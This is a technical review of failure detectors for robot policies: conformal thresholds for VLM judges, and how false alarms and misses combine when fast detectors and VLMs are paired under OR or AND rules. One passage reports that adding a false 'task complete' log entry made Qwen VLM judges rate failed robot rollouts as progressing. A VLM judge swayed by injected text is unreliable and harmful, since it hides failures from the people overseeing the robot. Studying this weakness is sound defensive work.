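They start at a very high λ, such as 0.999, and count how often the model disagrees with people on the calibration examples above it. From that count they compute an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, as in the table of test rollouts above but at 90% confidence. If the limit is at most 10%, they lower λ and test again. They stop at the first failed test and keep the last λ that passed, because trying thresholds in arbitrary order and keeping the best one would make it more likely that a bad threshold passes by luck. A test needs at least 22 judgments to pass, even if the model and people agree on all of them.

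They set thresholds on 500 examples of people's preferences between summaries and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data:

| Method | Cases judged | Splits that met the 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, confidence cutoff fixed at 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, cutoff chosen from the measured error alone | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three models in sequence, with the upper limit | 55.7% | 90.8% |

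The second row shows the risk of setting a monitor's threshold by its measured error rate. Even with 500 examples, the threshold missed its target in more than half of the splits because it left no margin for chance variation. The third method starts with a small model and passes uncertain cases to larger ones, so GPT-4-turbo made only 43.5% of the judgments.

The guarantee limits the share of wrong verdicts among all the verdicts the model gives, not the false-alarm rate. This measure has the same weakness as plain accuracy. If a robot succeeds in 95% of its rollouts, a judge that always answers "ok" meets the 90% requirement. A robot monitor would therefore need separate limits for successes and failures. Abstaining also carries a risk that it doesn't carry for summaries, because a robot keeps moving while the monitor waits for another judge.

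### Changes that break the guarantee

A new task or scene can change how successful rollouts score. Navasardyan and colleagues found large differences in accuracy between sources for every capable VLM, so a threshold set on one task has no guaranteed error rate on the next. Conditions can also change slowly within the same task. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operator behaviour can invalidate a conformal threshold. After improving their robot's policy with human corrections, Yuan and colleagues recalibrated the VLM because the new policy proposed different plans.

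A new prompt can change the scores even if the VLM's verdicts stay the same. Kim and Kang scored the same answers after the bare question and then after the prompt that had produced them, and the average token probability rose from 0.15 to 0.73. The order of the scores changed too, so rescaling the old threshold wouldn't have corrected for the new prompt. A new version of the VLM may also change the scores, and a hosted model may be updated without the team's involvement.

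Extra text in the prompt can also lead to wrong verdicts. In one example from *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (2026), a robot was supposed to pass a pen from its left arm to its right, but the right arm never took it. Qwen correctly classified the robot as losing progress based on the images. After the researchers added a false log entry marking the task as complete, Qwen classified the robot as making progress. With logs like this, open Qwen models accepted most near-miss failures, while the GPT and Claude models tested barely changed their verdicts on single clips. Calibrating on successful rollouts can't reveal this problem, because the log entry is true in those rollouts. The false-alarm guarantee would still hold, but the monitor would miss more failures.

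A team that has kept its recordings can recalibrate for a new prompt or model without moving the robot. The VLM's score depends only on the recorded images and text, so the team can run the old successful rollouts through the new version. But it can't also use those recordings to choose the prompt. If it tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the fewest false alarms on the calibration rollouts, those rollouts will score lower than new successes, and the threshold will be too low.

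Wrong labels can push the threshold in either direction. Suppose a team saves time by letting a VLM decide which rollouts succeeded. On 100 real clips, half of them successes, the OSCAR judge agreed with people on 78. It accepted 33 of the 50 successes and, by mistake, 5 of the 50 failures. A calibration set of those 38 rollouts would be 13% failures. With a 5% target, the threshold would be the largest of the 38 peaks, which could easily belong to one of the five failures. If so, the threshold would be too high, and the monitor would miss similar failures.

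The 17 rejected successes have the opposite effect. They are probably the ones that look least like successes, so they would tend to have high failure scores, and leaving them out makes the threshold too low. The false-alarm rate on real successes could then exceed its target. (This is worst when the same VLM both labels the rollouts and monitors the robot, because the labels would hide its own mistakes.)

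Even when the guarantee holds, the monitor may be useless. If a score ranks failures no higher than successes, a threshold that flags 5% of successes also flags only about 5% of failures. Park and colleagues, for example, tested four scores based on how uncertain OpenVLA was about its next action, with conformal thresholds for false-alarm targets of 15% to 25%. Balanced accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.53, about the same as guessing.

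A few recorded failures are enough to show that a score is this bad, even if they are too few to guarantee a miss rate. If none of ten failures crosses the threshold, the calculation used for GPT-4o's ten clean rollouts shows, at 95% confidence, that the monitor catches at most 26% of failures like those.

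## Either detector can raise the alarm: how the error rates add up

Suppose a team has calibrated STAC to flag at most 5% of successful rollouts, and its VLM to flag at most 10%. Under the OR rule, how often the robot stops depends on both thresholds and on whether the detectors flag the same rollouts.

### Adding up the errors

Let a be the fast tier's false-alarm rate, b the VLM's, and c the share of successful rollouts that both flag. Adding a and b counts the shared rollouts twice, so the pair's false-alarm rate is

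a + b − c.

The overlap c is between zero and the smaller of a and b, so the pair's rate is between the larger of the two rates and their sum. If the detectors err independently, c = ab and the pair's rate is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

With 100 successful rollouts, of which STAC flags 5 and the VLM flags 10, the robot stops in 10 if all of STAC's flags are shared and in 15 if none are. Independence predicts 14.5, which is almost the worst case. This is always so when both rates are low, because ab is then tiny. A team that simply adds the two rates will rarely be far off unless something makes the detectors err together. (A robot that hesitates before succeeding might do it, because the replanning raises STAC's running sum while the VLM's images show little progress.)

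The pair misses only the failures that both detectors miss. If the separate miss rates are m₁ and m₂, the pair's miss rate can't exceed the smaller of them, and it equals m₁m₂ if the misses are independent. It can be as low as zero, unless m₁ and m₂ add up to more than 1. Suppose STAC misses 40 of 100 failures and the VLM misses 20. The pair then misses between 0 and 20, with 8 expected if the misses are independent. If the pair misses 20, STAC has caught no failures that the VLM missed, so including it only adds false alarms.

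### Sentinel's results, in counts

In the box tests where most failures were erratic, STAC's false-alarm rate was 6% and GPT-4o's was 9%. The pair's rate should therefore lie between 9% and 15%, and would be 14.5% if the two detectors' false alarms were independent. Agia and colleagues report 13%.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The percentages for GPT-4o and for the pair are consistent with a set of 22 failures and 55 successes. STAC's catch rate of 99% is impossible with 22 failures, so it probably comes from a larger set. GPT-4o flagged five of the 55 successes and the pair flagged seven, so STAC added two. Seven out of 55 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate from about 5% to 24%.

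In the remaining tests, the percentages for each detector and for the pair are consistent with a single shared set of rollouts. The last column shows the combined rate expected if the two detectors raised alarms independently.

| Rollouts | STAC flagged | VLM flagged | Either flagged | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box, familiar sizes: 35 successes | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4.9 |
| Box, mainly task-progress: 52 failures | 34 | 46 | 50 | 49.9 |
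| Cloth: 44 successes | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5.8 |
| Cloth: 34 failures | 4 | 29 | 30 | 29.6 |
| Real chair: 10 successes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Real chair: 10 failures | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9.8 |

Every observed count is within one rollout of the prediction. But the case for pairing two specialised detectors implies something stronger than independence. If the VLM handles the failures that STAC can't, it should catch a larger share of the failures STAC misses than of those STAC catches. In the box test, it caught about the same share of each, 16 of the 18 that STAC missed (89%) and 30 of the 34 that STAC caught (88%).

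The detectors' specialisation shows up in the differences between tests. In the box test with mainly erratic failures, STAC caught 99% of failures and the VLM caught 77%. In the one with mainly task-progress failures, STAC caught 65% and the VLM 88%, and in the cloth test STAC caught 12% and the VLM 85%. A team that doesn't know which kind of failure its policy will produce therefore gains more from using both detectors than any single test suggests.

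The cloth test shows the opposite. Adding STAC to Claude's majority vote caught one more failure, bringing the detection rate to 88%, but also falsely flagged two more successes, raising the false alarm rate from 7% to 11%. Improving the VLM had a larger effect. The pair caught 28 failures and raised nine false alarms with Claude's basic prompt, but caught 30 failures and raised five false alarms with the majority vote.

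The chair test provides little evidence about how the two detectors' errors combine. The pair caught all ten failures because the VLM's single miss was not one of STAC's two, which would happen by chance four times in five. Ten catches out of ten are also compatible with a true catch rate as low as 74%. The VLM raised no false alarms in the ten successful runs, so those runs can't show whether the detectors' false alarms overlap.

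Agia and colleagues report in their abstract that Sentinel detects 18% more failures than either detector alone. Averaged with equal weight across the erratic tests, the task-progress tests and the chair tests, the detection rate was 98% for the two detectors together, 85% for the VLM alone and 74% for STAC alone. The combined rate is only 13 percentage points above the VLM's, so the 18% is probably the gain over the average of the two detectors.

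### When the policy rarely fails

These tests contain far more failures than a robot in regular use should have. In the 87 rollouts of the task-progress box test, the policy failed 60% of the time. Adding the VLM to STAC there caught 16 more of the 52 failures and stopped four more of the 35 successes. If those rates stayed the same over 1,000 rollouts, the balance would depend heavily on how good the policy was:

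| Policy's failure rate | Extra failures caught | Extra successes stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 185 | 46 |
| 20% | 62 | 91 |
| 5% | 15 | 109 |

With the best policy, each extra failure caught comes with about seven unnecessary stops. This may still be worthwhile if a failure breaks something and a stop takes a few seconds of someone's time. But a pair that looks excellent on a balanced test set can become a nuisance as the policy improves, even though neither detector has got worse.

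### The guarantee covers only STAC

Even when STAC's conformal guarantee holds, it limits only STAC's own false-alarm rate. If that limit is δ and the VLM's true false-alarm rate is b, the pair's rate can be as high as δ + b. Agia and colleagues never calibrated the VLM, so b has no guaranteed limit. GPT-4o raised four false alarms in 35 successes on familiar boxes, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 24%.

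Agia and colleagues make no claim about the pair's error rate, and they note that the OR rule may increase false alarms in the worst case. They chose it partly because they assumed they had no recordings of failures, and so no data from which to learn how to weight the detectors. The rule also makes it easy to trace an alarm to one detector, and neither detector has to wait for the other, which is useful when a hosted VLM responds slowly. They suggest conformal calibration to control the VLM's false alarms, and joint calibration of both detectors as future work.

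### Pairs of fast scores

When either of two detectors can raise the alarm, the monitor's false-alarm rate can exceed its limit even if each detector stays within that limit. *VLA-FAIL* illustrates the problem, although it combines two fast scores rather than a fast score and a vision-language model. One score measures how much consecutive action chunks disagree, relative to the robot's speed. The other measures how far the policy's final-layer features lie from those on its training data. The monitor raises an alarm when either score crosses its threshold, and each threshold is set from 20 successful rollouts to target a 5% false-alarm rate.

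With 20 calibration rollouts, the conformal formula sets each threshold at the highest calibration peak, which limits each score's false-alarm rate to 1/21, or 4.8%. Because either score can raise the alarm, the limit for the pair is the sum, 2/21, or 9.5%. *VLA-FAIL* doesn't divide the 5% false-alarm target between the scores or recalibrate the pair, and it offers no formal guarantee.

The paper tests two policies on six real tasks. Averaged over 11 of the 12 combinations, the two scores had false-alarm rates of 7% and 5%, and the pair had 9.5%. (The published results for the other combination exactly repeat those of its neighbour, probably by mistake.) The match with the limit is a coincidence, since some of these rates come from only a handful of successes. More telling is how much the overlap varies:

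| Task and policy | Chunk disagreement | Unfamiliar features | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, π0.5 | 25% | 12% | 33% |
| Kitchen, π0.5 | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| Kitchen, X-VLA | 14% | 7% | 14% |
| Cups, X-VLA | 3% | 8% | 8% |

In the kitchen task with π0.5, the two detectors' false alarms don't overlap, so the pair's false alarm rate is the sum of their individual rates. With X-VLA, a smaller policy, the pair's rate is no higher than the larger of the two individual rates. The overlap measured with one policy may therefore not hold for another, even on the same task.

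Combining two mediocre scores can help a lot when their misses differ enough. On a stacking task with π0.5, two such scores caught 35% and 53% of failures separately and 66% together, close to the 70% expected if their misses were independent, with no false alarms.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) applies the OR rule to two scores that have more in common. A network trained on successful and failed rollouts scores the current camera images. A second network predicts how the first one's internal representation will change if the robot carries out its planned actions, and the first network's output layer scores that prediction. Each score has its own threshold, calibrated on successful rollouts.

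Liu and colleagues tested four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark. Compared with the better single score, the pair's balanced accuracy changed by +0.6, +2.7, −1.0 and +1.8 percentage points. The three gains are small for adding a second detector, and the other change is a loss, perhaps because both scores depend on the same representation and so miss many of the same failures. The average detection time fell in all four cases, by 4% to 8% of a rollout. But they count a missed failure as detected at the end of the rollout, so the average falls both when alarms come earlier and when the pair catches more failures.

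Neither of these monitors includes a VLM. *VLA-FAIL* suggests adding one to catch failures in which the policy confidently stops or ignores its instruction. Liu and colleagues discuss two earlier hybrid monitors, FIPER and Sentinel, and only Sentinel combines a score from the policy with a VLM. The empirical evidence for raising an alarm when either the score or the VLM flags a failure therefore still comes mainly from Sentinel's few hundred rollouts, which used VLMs from 2024.

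### Splitting the allowance

The simplest way to control the pair's false-alarm rate is to split the target rate δ between the detectors, so that δ₁ + δ₂ = δ. If the fast tier's threshold guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most δ₁ and the VLM's guarantees at most δ₂, the pair's rate is at most δ, however much their errors overlap. The team can calibrate both thresholds on the same successful rollouts.

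The main drawback of splitting the error target between two detectors is that it requires more calibration data. For a 5% target, an equal split gives each detector 2.5%, which requires 39 calibration successes instead of 19, and a split of 4% and 1% requires 99. The lowest combined error rate that M successes can guarantee is 2/(M + 1), which is 18% for the ten successes from the chair task.

An equal split is rarely the best one, particularly when the VLM's score has only a few possible values. In an invented example, a team wants a 10% limit, and its VLM score is the share of five prompts that return "failure". The team has 99 successes and 40 failures from earlier testing. The VLM's peak score was 0.8 in one success, 0.6 in three, 0.4 in nine and lower in the rest. The team tries several splits on these recordings:

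| Fast tier's share | VLM's share | "Failure" votes needed | Failures caught by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | VLM off | 24 |
| 9% | 1% | 5 of 5 | 29 |
| 8% | 2% | 4 of 5 | 34 |
| 5% | 5% | 3 of 5 | 32 |

Giving the VLM 2% instead of 1% lets it raise an alarm on four votes instead of five, and the pair catches five more failures. A share of 3% or 4% would change nothing, because the threshold would still be 0.6. At 5%, three votes are enough, but the fast tier's share is so much smaller that it loses more detections than the VLM gains. The team should give the fast tier 8% and the VLM 2%.

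It then has to keep that choice fixed and calibrate both thresholds on new successes, as it does after choosing a prompt. A 2% limit requires at least 49 new successes.

Without recorded failures, the team has to decide by judgment. One reason to favour the fast tier is that a smaller share makes it slower as well as less sensitive. In the earlier table of running sums, the strongly jittering robot crosses a threshold of 0.60 after 2.4 seconds but would take 4.0 seconds to cross 0.90. The VLM's alarms can't come earlier than its scheduled queries, so a stricter threshold often makes it miss more failures rather than detect them later.

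### One threshold for the pair

Splitting the allowance assumes the worst case, in which the detectors never flag the same success. If they often do, part of the allowance goes unused. With 99 calibration successes, a 10% target and an equal split, each threshold is at that detector's fifth-highest peak, so four rollouts are above it. If both detectors flag three of the same rollouts, the pair flags only five successes, although a 10% target allows nine. The team could lower both thresholds until the pair flags nine. Each detector might then flag seven, with five in common, and both would catch more failures.

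*Max-Rank* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method of this kind for running several conformal predictions at once. The method ranks the calibration cases separately on each score, keeps each case's highest rank, and sets one threshold on those ranks. Ranks are needed because the raw scores have different scales. The fast tier's running sum of distances might reach 40, while a share of votes never exceeds 1, so the fast tier's raw score would nearly always be the larger.

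They tested the method on website-traffic data, predicting three quantities with intervals that should all be right at once 90% of the time. Without correction, all three were right 83% of the time. Splitting the 10% error allowance among the three intervals raised this to 95%, which was more cautious than required, while the joint method gave 91% with intervals 31% narrower on average.

Their procedure has a catch for robot teams, because it ranks the calibration cases against one another. With 19 successes and a 5% target, the joint threshold is the highest of the 19 combined ranks. That is always 19, because some rollout has to come top on each score. Each detector's threshold is therefore its own highest peak, exactly as if it had the full 5% to itself. If the detectors err independently, the pair's false-alarm rate is

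1 − 0.95² = 9.75%,

nearly twice the target. The problem is that every calibration rollout belongs to the group that determines its rank, while a new rollout does not, so the two kinds of rank are not exchangeable. The error shrinks with more data. With 99 successes the rate would be about 6%. In simulations, Timans and colleagues found that unrelated tests needed roughly 100 cases each, which would mean 200 successes for two detectors.

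A team can avoid the problem by fitting the ranks on separate data:

1. Set aside some successful rollouts as a reference set.
2. For any other rollout, find the share of reference rollouts with a lower peak score, once for the fast tier and once for the VLM.
3. Take the larger of the two shares as the rollout's joint score.
4. Compute joint scores for M further successes and set the threshold at their conformal quantile.

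If a rollout's fast peak is higher than 91% of the reference peaks and its VLM peak is higher than 40%, its joint score is 0.91, the larger of the two. Calibration and new rollouts go through the same fixed calculation, so the usual guarantee applies to the pair, however much the two detectors' alarms overlap. At runtime, the joint threshold translates into one threshold for each detector. The robot can stop as soon as either detector crosses its threshold, so the fast tier doesn't have to wait for the VLM.

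*VLA-FAIL* combines its two scores by rank, but only to compare detectors without choosing thresholds. Its monitor uses a separately calibrated threshold for each score.

The reference set can't be too small. No joint score can exceed 1, the value for a rollout that is above every reference peak on either score. With 20 reference successes, a new success has about a 9% chance of this if the scores are independent. A team with a 5% target would then usually get a threshold of 1, and the monitor would never raise an alarm. Dividing each score by a high percentile of its reference peaks, instead of ranking it, removes the ceiling. (This fails if that percentile is zero, as it could be for a VLM that rarely returns "failure".)

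If the VLM gives only a verdict and no score, the joint score needs no reference set. It can be set to infinity if the VLM returns "failure" at any query, and to the fast tier's peak score otherwise. The VLM's false alarms then use up the allowed error rate first, and the fast tier gets the rest.

With Sentinel's 35 successful rollouts on familiar boxes and a 10% target, the conformal threshold would be the 33rd smallest joint score, so at most two rollouts could be above it. GPT-4o flagged four, so the threshold would be infinite and the monitor would never raise an alarm. With a 20% target, six rollouts could be above the threshold, so STAC could flag two more besides GPT-4o's four. The lowest false-alarm limit these rollouts could guarantee with the VLM switched on is 5/36, or about 14%. Guaranteeing 10% would require a better VLM, or at least a score that lets the monitor ignore the VLM's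 weaker "failure" verdicts.

Whether joint ranking is worth the extra rollouts depends on how much the detectors' false alarms overlap. For a 10% target, it raises each detector's allowance from 5% to at most 10%, when the false alarms coincide completely, and to only 5.1% when they are independent. Only one of the ten false alarms that Sentinel raised in the familiar-box and cloth tests came from both detectors, so splitting the allowance would have done almost as well without needing a reference set. Joint ranking would be more useful for pairs like *VLA-FAIL*'s scores on X-VLA, where the false alarms overlapped heavily.

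## The VLM reviews what the fast detector flags: fewer false alarms, more misses

Under the OR rule, the robot stops whenever the fast detector flags something unusual, even if it is only a person walking past. To avoid such stops, Rolland and colleagues designed their monitor, FIDeL (Failure Identification in Demonstration Learning), so that a VLM reviews each flag first. The review removes false alarms, but it can also remove alarms about real failures.

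### From a camera frame to a verdict

FIDeL starts from at most a few dozen demonstrations of the task. It uses half of them to build a memory of normal execution and the other half to set the thresholds. It needs no examples of failure and no access to the policy.

To build the memory, a pretrained vision network divides each camera frame into patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers, called features. For every patch at every moment of the task, the memory stores the mean and standard deviation of each feature across the demonstrations.

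While the robot works, FIDeL compares the current frame with the memory of each moment t. The cost c(p, q) is the distance between the features of a current patch p and a stored patch q, with each feature scaled by its standard deviation. FIDeL then uses *optimal transport*, which finds the cheapest way to match all the current patches to all the stored ones:

Wₜ = min Σ γ(p, q) c(p, q),

where γ(p, q) is the weight that a matching puts on the pair, every patch has the same total weight, and the minimum runs over all possible matchings. The anomaly score is the smallest Wₜ over all moments. The moment that gives this minimum is also FIDeL's estimate of how far the task has got.

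Suppose a frame has only two patches, and an object has moved from the left one to the right one. Comparing each patch with the one in the same position might give a distance of 5 per patch, while matching them crosswise gives 1. Optimal transport uses the crosswise matching, so a small shift in an object's position barely raises the score. Searching over all moments makes the score similarly tolerant of timing, so a robot that works more slowly than the demonstrators still matches the memory.

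Some parts of the image vary more than others, so each patch has its own limit at each moment:

limit = μ + ρh.

Here μ is the patch's average score at that moment in one part of the calibration demonstrations, and ρ reflects how much that score normally varies. The multiplier h is a conformal quantile of the largest deviations in the remaining demonstrations. In an invented example with h = 3, a background patch with μ = 1.0 and ρ = 0.2 has a limit of 1.6, while a patch near the gripper with μ = 2.0 and ρ = 0.6 has a limit of 3.8. A score of 2.5 is then anomalous in the background but normal near the gripper. FIDeL flags the frame if more than a user-chosen percentage of patches exceed their limits.

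Only flagged frames go to the VLM, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters. For each one, the VLM receives the frame, the task description, a demonstration frame from the matching moment, and a heatmap of the patches hardest to match. It is prompted to identify what is unusual and then classify it as benign or a failure.

In one coffee-pouring video, the heatmap lights up in the top left corner, where someone is walking in the background. In another, it lights up where a cup has spilled. Both frames differ from the demonstrations, and the size of the difference doesn't show which one is a failure. The VLM can use the task description to dismiss the passer-by and confirm the spill. In the soldering task, the benign anomaly is stray screws on the work surface and the failure is a dropped soldering iron.

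### What FIDeL's threshold guarantees

Rolland and colleagues state that the limits control the false-positive rate if the calibration data and new data are exchangeable. But the repeated splitting leaves few demonstrations for the last step. If a team has 40 demonstrations, 20 go into the memory, and splitting the rest evenly leaves ten for averages and ten for deviations. The lowest false-alarm rate that ten deviations can guarantee is 9.1%. FIDeL also calibrates on demonstrations instead of the policy's own rollouts, which raised false alarms when Agia and colleagues tried it with STAC.

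A more basic limitation is that the demonstrations show the task under normal conditions. If nobody walked past during calibration, a rollout with a passer-by is not exchangeable with the calibration data, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The false-alarm rate in such rollouts depends on the VLM, which has no calibrated threshold.

### Results, counted frame by frame

For testing, Rolland and colleagues recorded BotFails, a dataset of 646 videos with 414,359 labeled frames, covering six domestic and four industrial tasks. People controlled the robot remotely and introduced anomalies on purpose. The labels separate failures from benign anomalies. In a second dataset, a learned policy called ACT does the soldering task.

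FIDeL's anomaly score, before any threshold or VLM review was applied, had an area under the ROC curve of 70.5% on BotFails, compared with 65.2% for the next best method. On the soldering data, FIDeL reached 86.7%, while STAC reached 53.6%, little better than guessing. These figures count every anomaly as something to detect, including the benign ones.

When benign anomalies counted as normal instead, the detector's true negative rate on the soldering task fell by 23 points. At least 23% of the frames without a failure must have contained a benign anomaly, because the relabeling doesn't affect the other frames. A robot in a closed workcell would probably encounter far fewer benign anomalies and gain less from the VLM's review.

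With the VLM filter, FIDeL flagged 85.8% of the failure frames and left 74.8% of the non-failure frames unflagged. Rolland and colleagues don't specify which dataset these rates come from. In their plot of one soldering rollout, the VLM removes a number of false alarms and adds a few misses.

On BotFails, FIDeL's accuracy at detecting failures was 17.38 points higher than existing methods'. Part of this lead comes from the choice of test, because BotFails counts flagged benign anomalies as errors and FAIL-Detect, one of the methods compared, has no step for dismissing them.

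Rolland and colleagues also report a "weighted accuracy" of 78.65% on BotFails and 77.71% on the soldering data. Their formula computes ordinary accuracy, the share of all frames classified correctly. Combined with the two rates above, this accuracy implies that 65% of frames were free of failure if the rates come from BotFails, or 74% if they come from the soldering data. A monitor that never raised an alarm would therefore have an accuracy of 65% or 74%, so the balanced accuracy of 80.3% is a better measure of what FIDeL adds.

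These rates can't be compared with Sentinel's, which count whole rollouts. A true negative rate of 74.8% means false alarms on 25.2% of the frames without a failure. BotFails videos average 641 frames, so a failure-free video of that length would contain about 160 false alarms. A robot that stopped at the first false alarm would interrupt about a quarter of its good attempts if the false alarms were concentrated in a few videos, and all of them if the false alarms were spread across every video.

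The catch rate changes in the other direction. FIDeL could have detected every failure and still flagged only 85.8% of failure frames. The labels also differ, since Sentinel's tests count an alarm at any time in a failed rollout as correct, while FIDeL's count an alarm one frame before the cup spills as false.

In the same comparison, Sentinel tended to label frames "normal". Rolland and colleagues suggest that it missed failures visible in the images but not in the robot's motion signals. This explanation fits STAC, which uses only planned actions, but not Sentinel's VLM, which receives images. Scoring each frame separately may be part of the reason, because a monitor designed to raise one alarm per rollout can detect a failure and still label most of the failure's frames normal.

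### How the error rates combine

Suppose the fast tier flags a share a of successful rollouts, and the VLM confirms at least one flag in a share r of those. The pair's false-alarm rate is

a × r.

Since r can't exceed 1, the pair's false-alarm rate can't exceed a. Any valid limit on the fast detector's false alarms therefore holds for the pair, no matter how bad the VLM is or how the two detectors' errors are related. Unlike the OR rule, the AND rule doesn't need a separate limit on the VLM's false alarms.

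For failures, let m be the fast tier's miss rate, and let d be the share of flagged failures in which the VLM dismisses every flag. The pair's miss rate is

m + (1 − m)d,

which is never less than m. The VLM can't recover a failure that the fast tier didn't flag, because it never receives the images.

For example, suppose the fast detector flags 30 of 100 successes and 90 of 100 failures. If the VLM confirms 20% of the flagged successes and 90% of the flagged failures, the pair raises six false alarms and catches 81 failures. Balanced accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.875, but the pair misses nine failures that the fast detector had caught.

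Both r and d describe whole rollouts, which often contain many flagged frames. Each flagged frame gives the VLM another chance to make an error, as repeated queries do, so a VLM that wrongly confirms 10% of flagged frames would usually remove fewer than 90% of the false alarms.

In Sentinel's cloth test (called Cover Object in the original study), STAC flagged only 4 of the 34 failures, so a VLM reviewing only those flags could catch at most 12% of failures. The published counts imply that Claude's majority vote also flagged three of those four. Requiring both detectors to agree would have caught 3 failures instead of the 30 that the OR rule caught, and would have stopped one successful run instead of five.

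The AND rule would work poorly with STAC even on erratic failures, almost all of which STAC catches alone. Agia and colleagues found these failures visually subtle and hard for a VLM to detect. If a reviewing VLM did no better than GPT-4o's 77% in the box test, the pair would miss nearly a quarter of them.

### Measuring the VLM on flagged cases

The VLM's false-alarm rate on ordinary successful rollouts would usually give too optimistic an estimate of r, because the fast detector sends the VLM the successes that look least normal.

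Suppose the VLM wrongly reports failure in 2% of ordinary successes and in 32% of successes with something odd in the scene. If 10% of successes are odd, its overall false alarm rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%. If the fast detector flags exactly the odd successes, the VLM wrongly confirms 32% of those flags, so the pair stops 0.1 × 32% = 3.2% of successful rollouts. That is more than six times the 0.5% we would get by applying the VLM's overall 5% rate to the flagged 10%.

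Flagged cases can also be hard because a small but suspicious difference often triggers the flag, and Liu and colleagues cite evidence that VLMs struggle with fine visual differences between successful and failed attempts. But flagged failures aren't always harder than average. A detector that compares images tends to flag failures with a visible sign, such as a spill, which may be among the easier ones for a VLM.

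Flagged successes are slow to collect. Showing with 95% confidence that the VLM wrongly confirms at most 5% of them requires 59 flagged successes with no wrong confirmations. If the fast tier flags 5% of successes, collecting those 59 takes about 1,200 successful rollouts. Staging benign anomalies, as in BotFails, is faster, but the result then depends on how closely the staged anomalies resemble real ones.

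Calibrating the pair as a whole requires much less data. It works for any fast detector that gives each frame a single score:

1. Collect M successful rollouts under the conditions of actual use, including whatever benign anomalies occur.
2. In each rollout, have the VLM review the frames in order of their fast score, starting with the highest, until it confirms one as a failure.
3. Record the fast score of that frame, or the lowest possible score if the VLM confirms none.
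4. Set the fast tier's threshold at the conformal quantile of the M recorded scores.

In use, the pair raises an alarm only if a frame scores above the threshold and the VLM confirms it. In a successful rollout, this requires a recorded score above the threshold, so the usual guarantee applies to the pair. A 5% target again needs only 19 rollouts.

This calibration can also catch more failures. Suppose the highest fast score across 19 successful rollouts is 9.0, caused by a passer-by, and the VLM correctly dismisses that alarm. The highest score among the alarms it wrongly confirms is 6.0. For a 5% false-alarm target, the fast tier alone would need a threshold of 9.0, but the pair can use 6.0, so failures that peak between 6.0 and 9.0 now reach the VLM. Review can therefore reduce misses at a fixed false-alarm target by allowing a lower threshold, although it can only add misses if the threshold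 stays the same.

The gain from a lower threshold depends on how well the fast detector's score separates failures from successes. In the cloth task, successive plans agreed about as much in most failures as in successes, so lowering STAC's threshold would probably send the VLM many successful rollouts for each extra failure.

### FIPER applies the AND rule to two fast scores

Römer and colleagues' detector, FIPER, has no VLM, but their paper compares the two rules directly. FIPER raises an alarm only if two scores exceed their thresholds at the same time step.

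One score measures how unfamiliar the camera images are. A network with fixed random weights processes the policy's internal representation of the images, and a second network learns to reproduce the first network's output on successful rollouts. The score is the size of the difference between the two outputs, which tends to be larger on unfamiliar images.

The other score measures how uncertain the policy is about its next actions. FIPER samples a batch of action chunks, divides the space around the robot into cells, and finds the share p of the sampled positions in each cell at each future step. The entropy is −Σ p log₂ p. If half the plans go left of an obstacle and half go right, in two tight clusters, the entropy is 1 bit however far apart they are, compared with 3 bits if the plans scatter evenly over eight cells. A clear choice between two good routes therefore adds little to the score.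 FIPER sums each score over a sliding window of recent steps, so a brief spike is less likely to trigger an alarm.

Römer and colleagues tried both rules with three kinds of threshold on five tasks and averaged the results over false-alarm targets from 1% to 10%. The "band" is a conformal threshold that follows the average score over time, much like FIDeL's limits. Detection time is a fraction of the longest rollout.

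| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes passed | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both scores | band | 72% | 84% | 0.47 |
| both scores | constant | 59% | 87% | 0.45 |
| both scores | separate for each moment | 92% | 65% | 0.30 |
| either score | band | 98% | 18% | 0.08 |
| either score | constant | 93% | 43% | 0.20 |
| either score | separate for each moment | 100% | 5% | 0.02 |

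With the band, requiring both scores to flag a failure, rather than either one, raises the share of successes that pass from 18% to 84%, but it also raises the share of failures missed from 2% to 28%. The monitor is slower too, because it has to wait for the later score.

Römer and colleagues prove that the AND rule preserves the false-alarm bound for the band and the constant threshold. The pair raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds, so it can't raise more false alarms than either score would alone. The AND rule's best catch rate, 92%, comes from the separate thresholds, which the proof doesn't cover.

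Even the covered thresholds produced more false alarms than their targets allowed on test rollouts that included altered conditions. Römer and colleagues suggest that more calibration data might help. They also trained the unfamiliarity score and set its threshold on the same successful rollouts, which probably made that threshold too low. A low threshold does less harm under the AND rule, because one valid threshold is enough to limit the pair's false alarms.

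The second score adds less than the average suggests. The uncertainty score alone caught 92% of failures and passed 56% of successes. FIPER also caught 92%, and passed 65%. But most of that nine-point gain comes from the real chair task, where the share of successes passed rose from 60% to 93% in a test set with only about 13 successes. In the three simulated tasks, the gain was one to three points. (FIPER also used different window lengths from the uncertainty score alone, so the AND rule may not account for the whole difference.)

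*VLA-FAIL* combines two similar scores with the OR rule instead, on the grounds that a policy can act smoothly in an unfamiliar state and still fail, so requiring both signals would miss failures. Römer and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a policy can often handle an unfamiliar scene and that uncertainty can rise briefly in a good rollout.

The OR rule worked for *VLA-FAIL* because the false-alarm rates of its two scores were low enough to add together. FIPER's unfamiliarity score flagged 55% of successes by itself, so an OR rule would have raised false alarms on at least that many. An AND rule misses every failure that either score misses, but it works for FIPER because each score catches about 90% of failures on its own.

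### Which failures suit which rule

| What happens | Either detector can raise the alarm | The VLM must confirm the flag |
|---|---|---|
| The arms jitter between two routes | STAC stops the robot without waiting | the VLM may dismiss a correct flag, because a single frame can look normal |
| A cup spills in a busy room | an image detector stops the robot for the spill, but also for passers-by | the VLM can dismiss the passers-by and confirm the spill |
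| The robot stalls halfway | the VLM can catch it at a scheduled query | FIDeL's detector probably flags nothing, so the VLM gets no query |
| The robot presses buttons in the wrong order | the VLM can catch it from the video | each frame may look normal, so the VLM gets no query |

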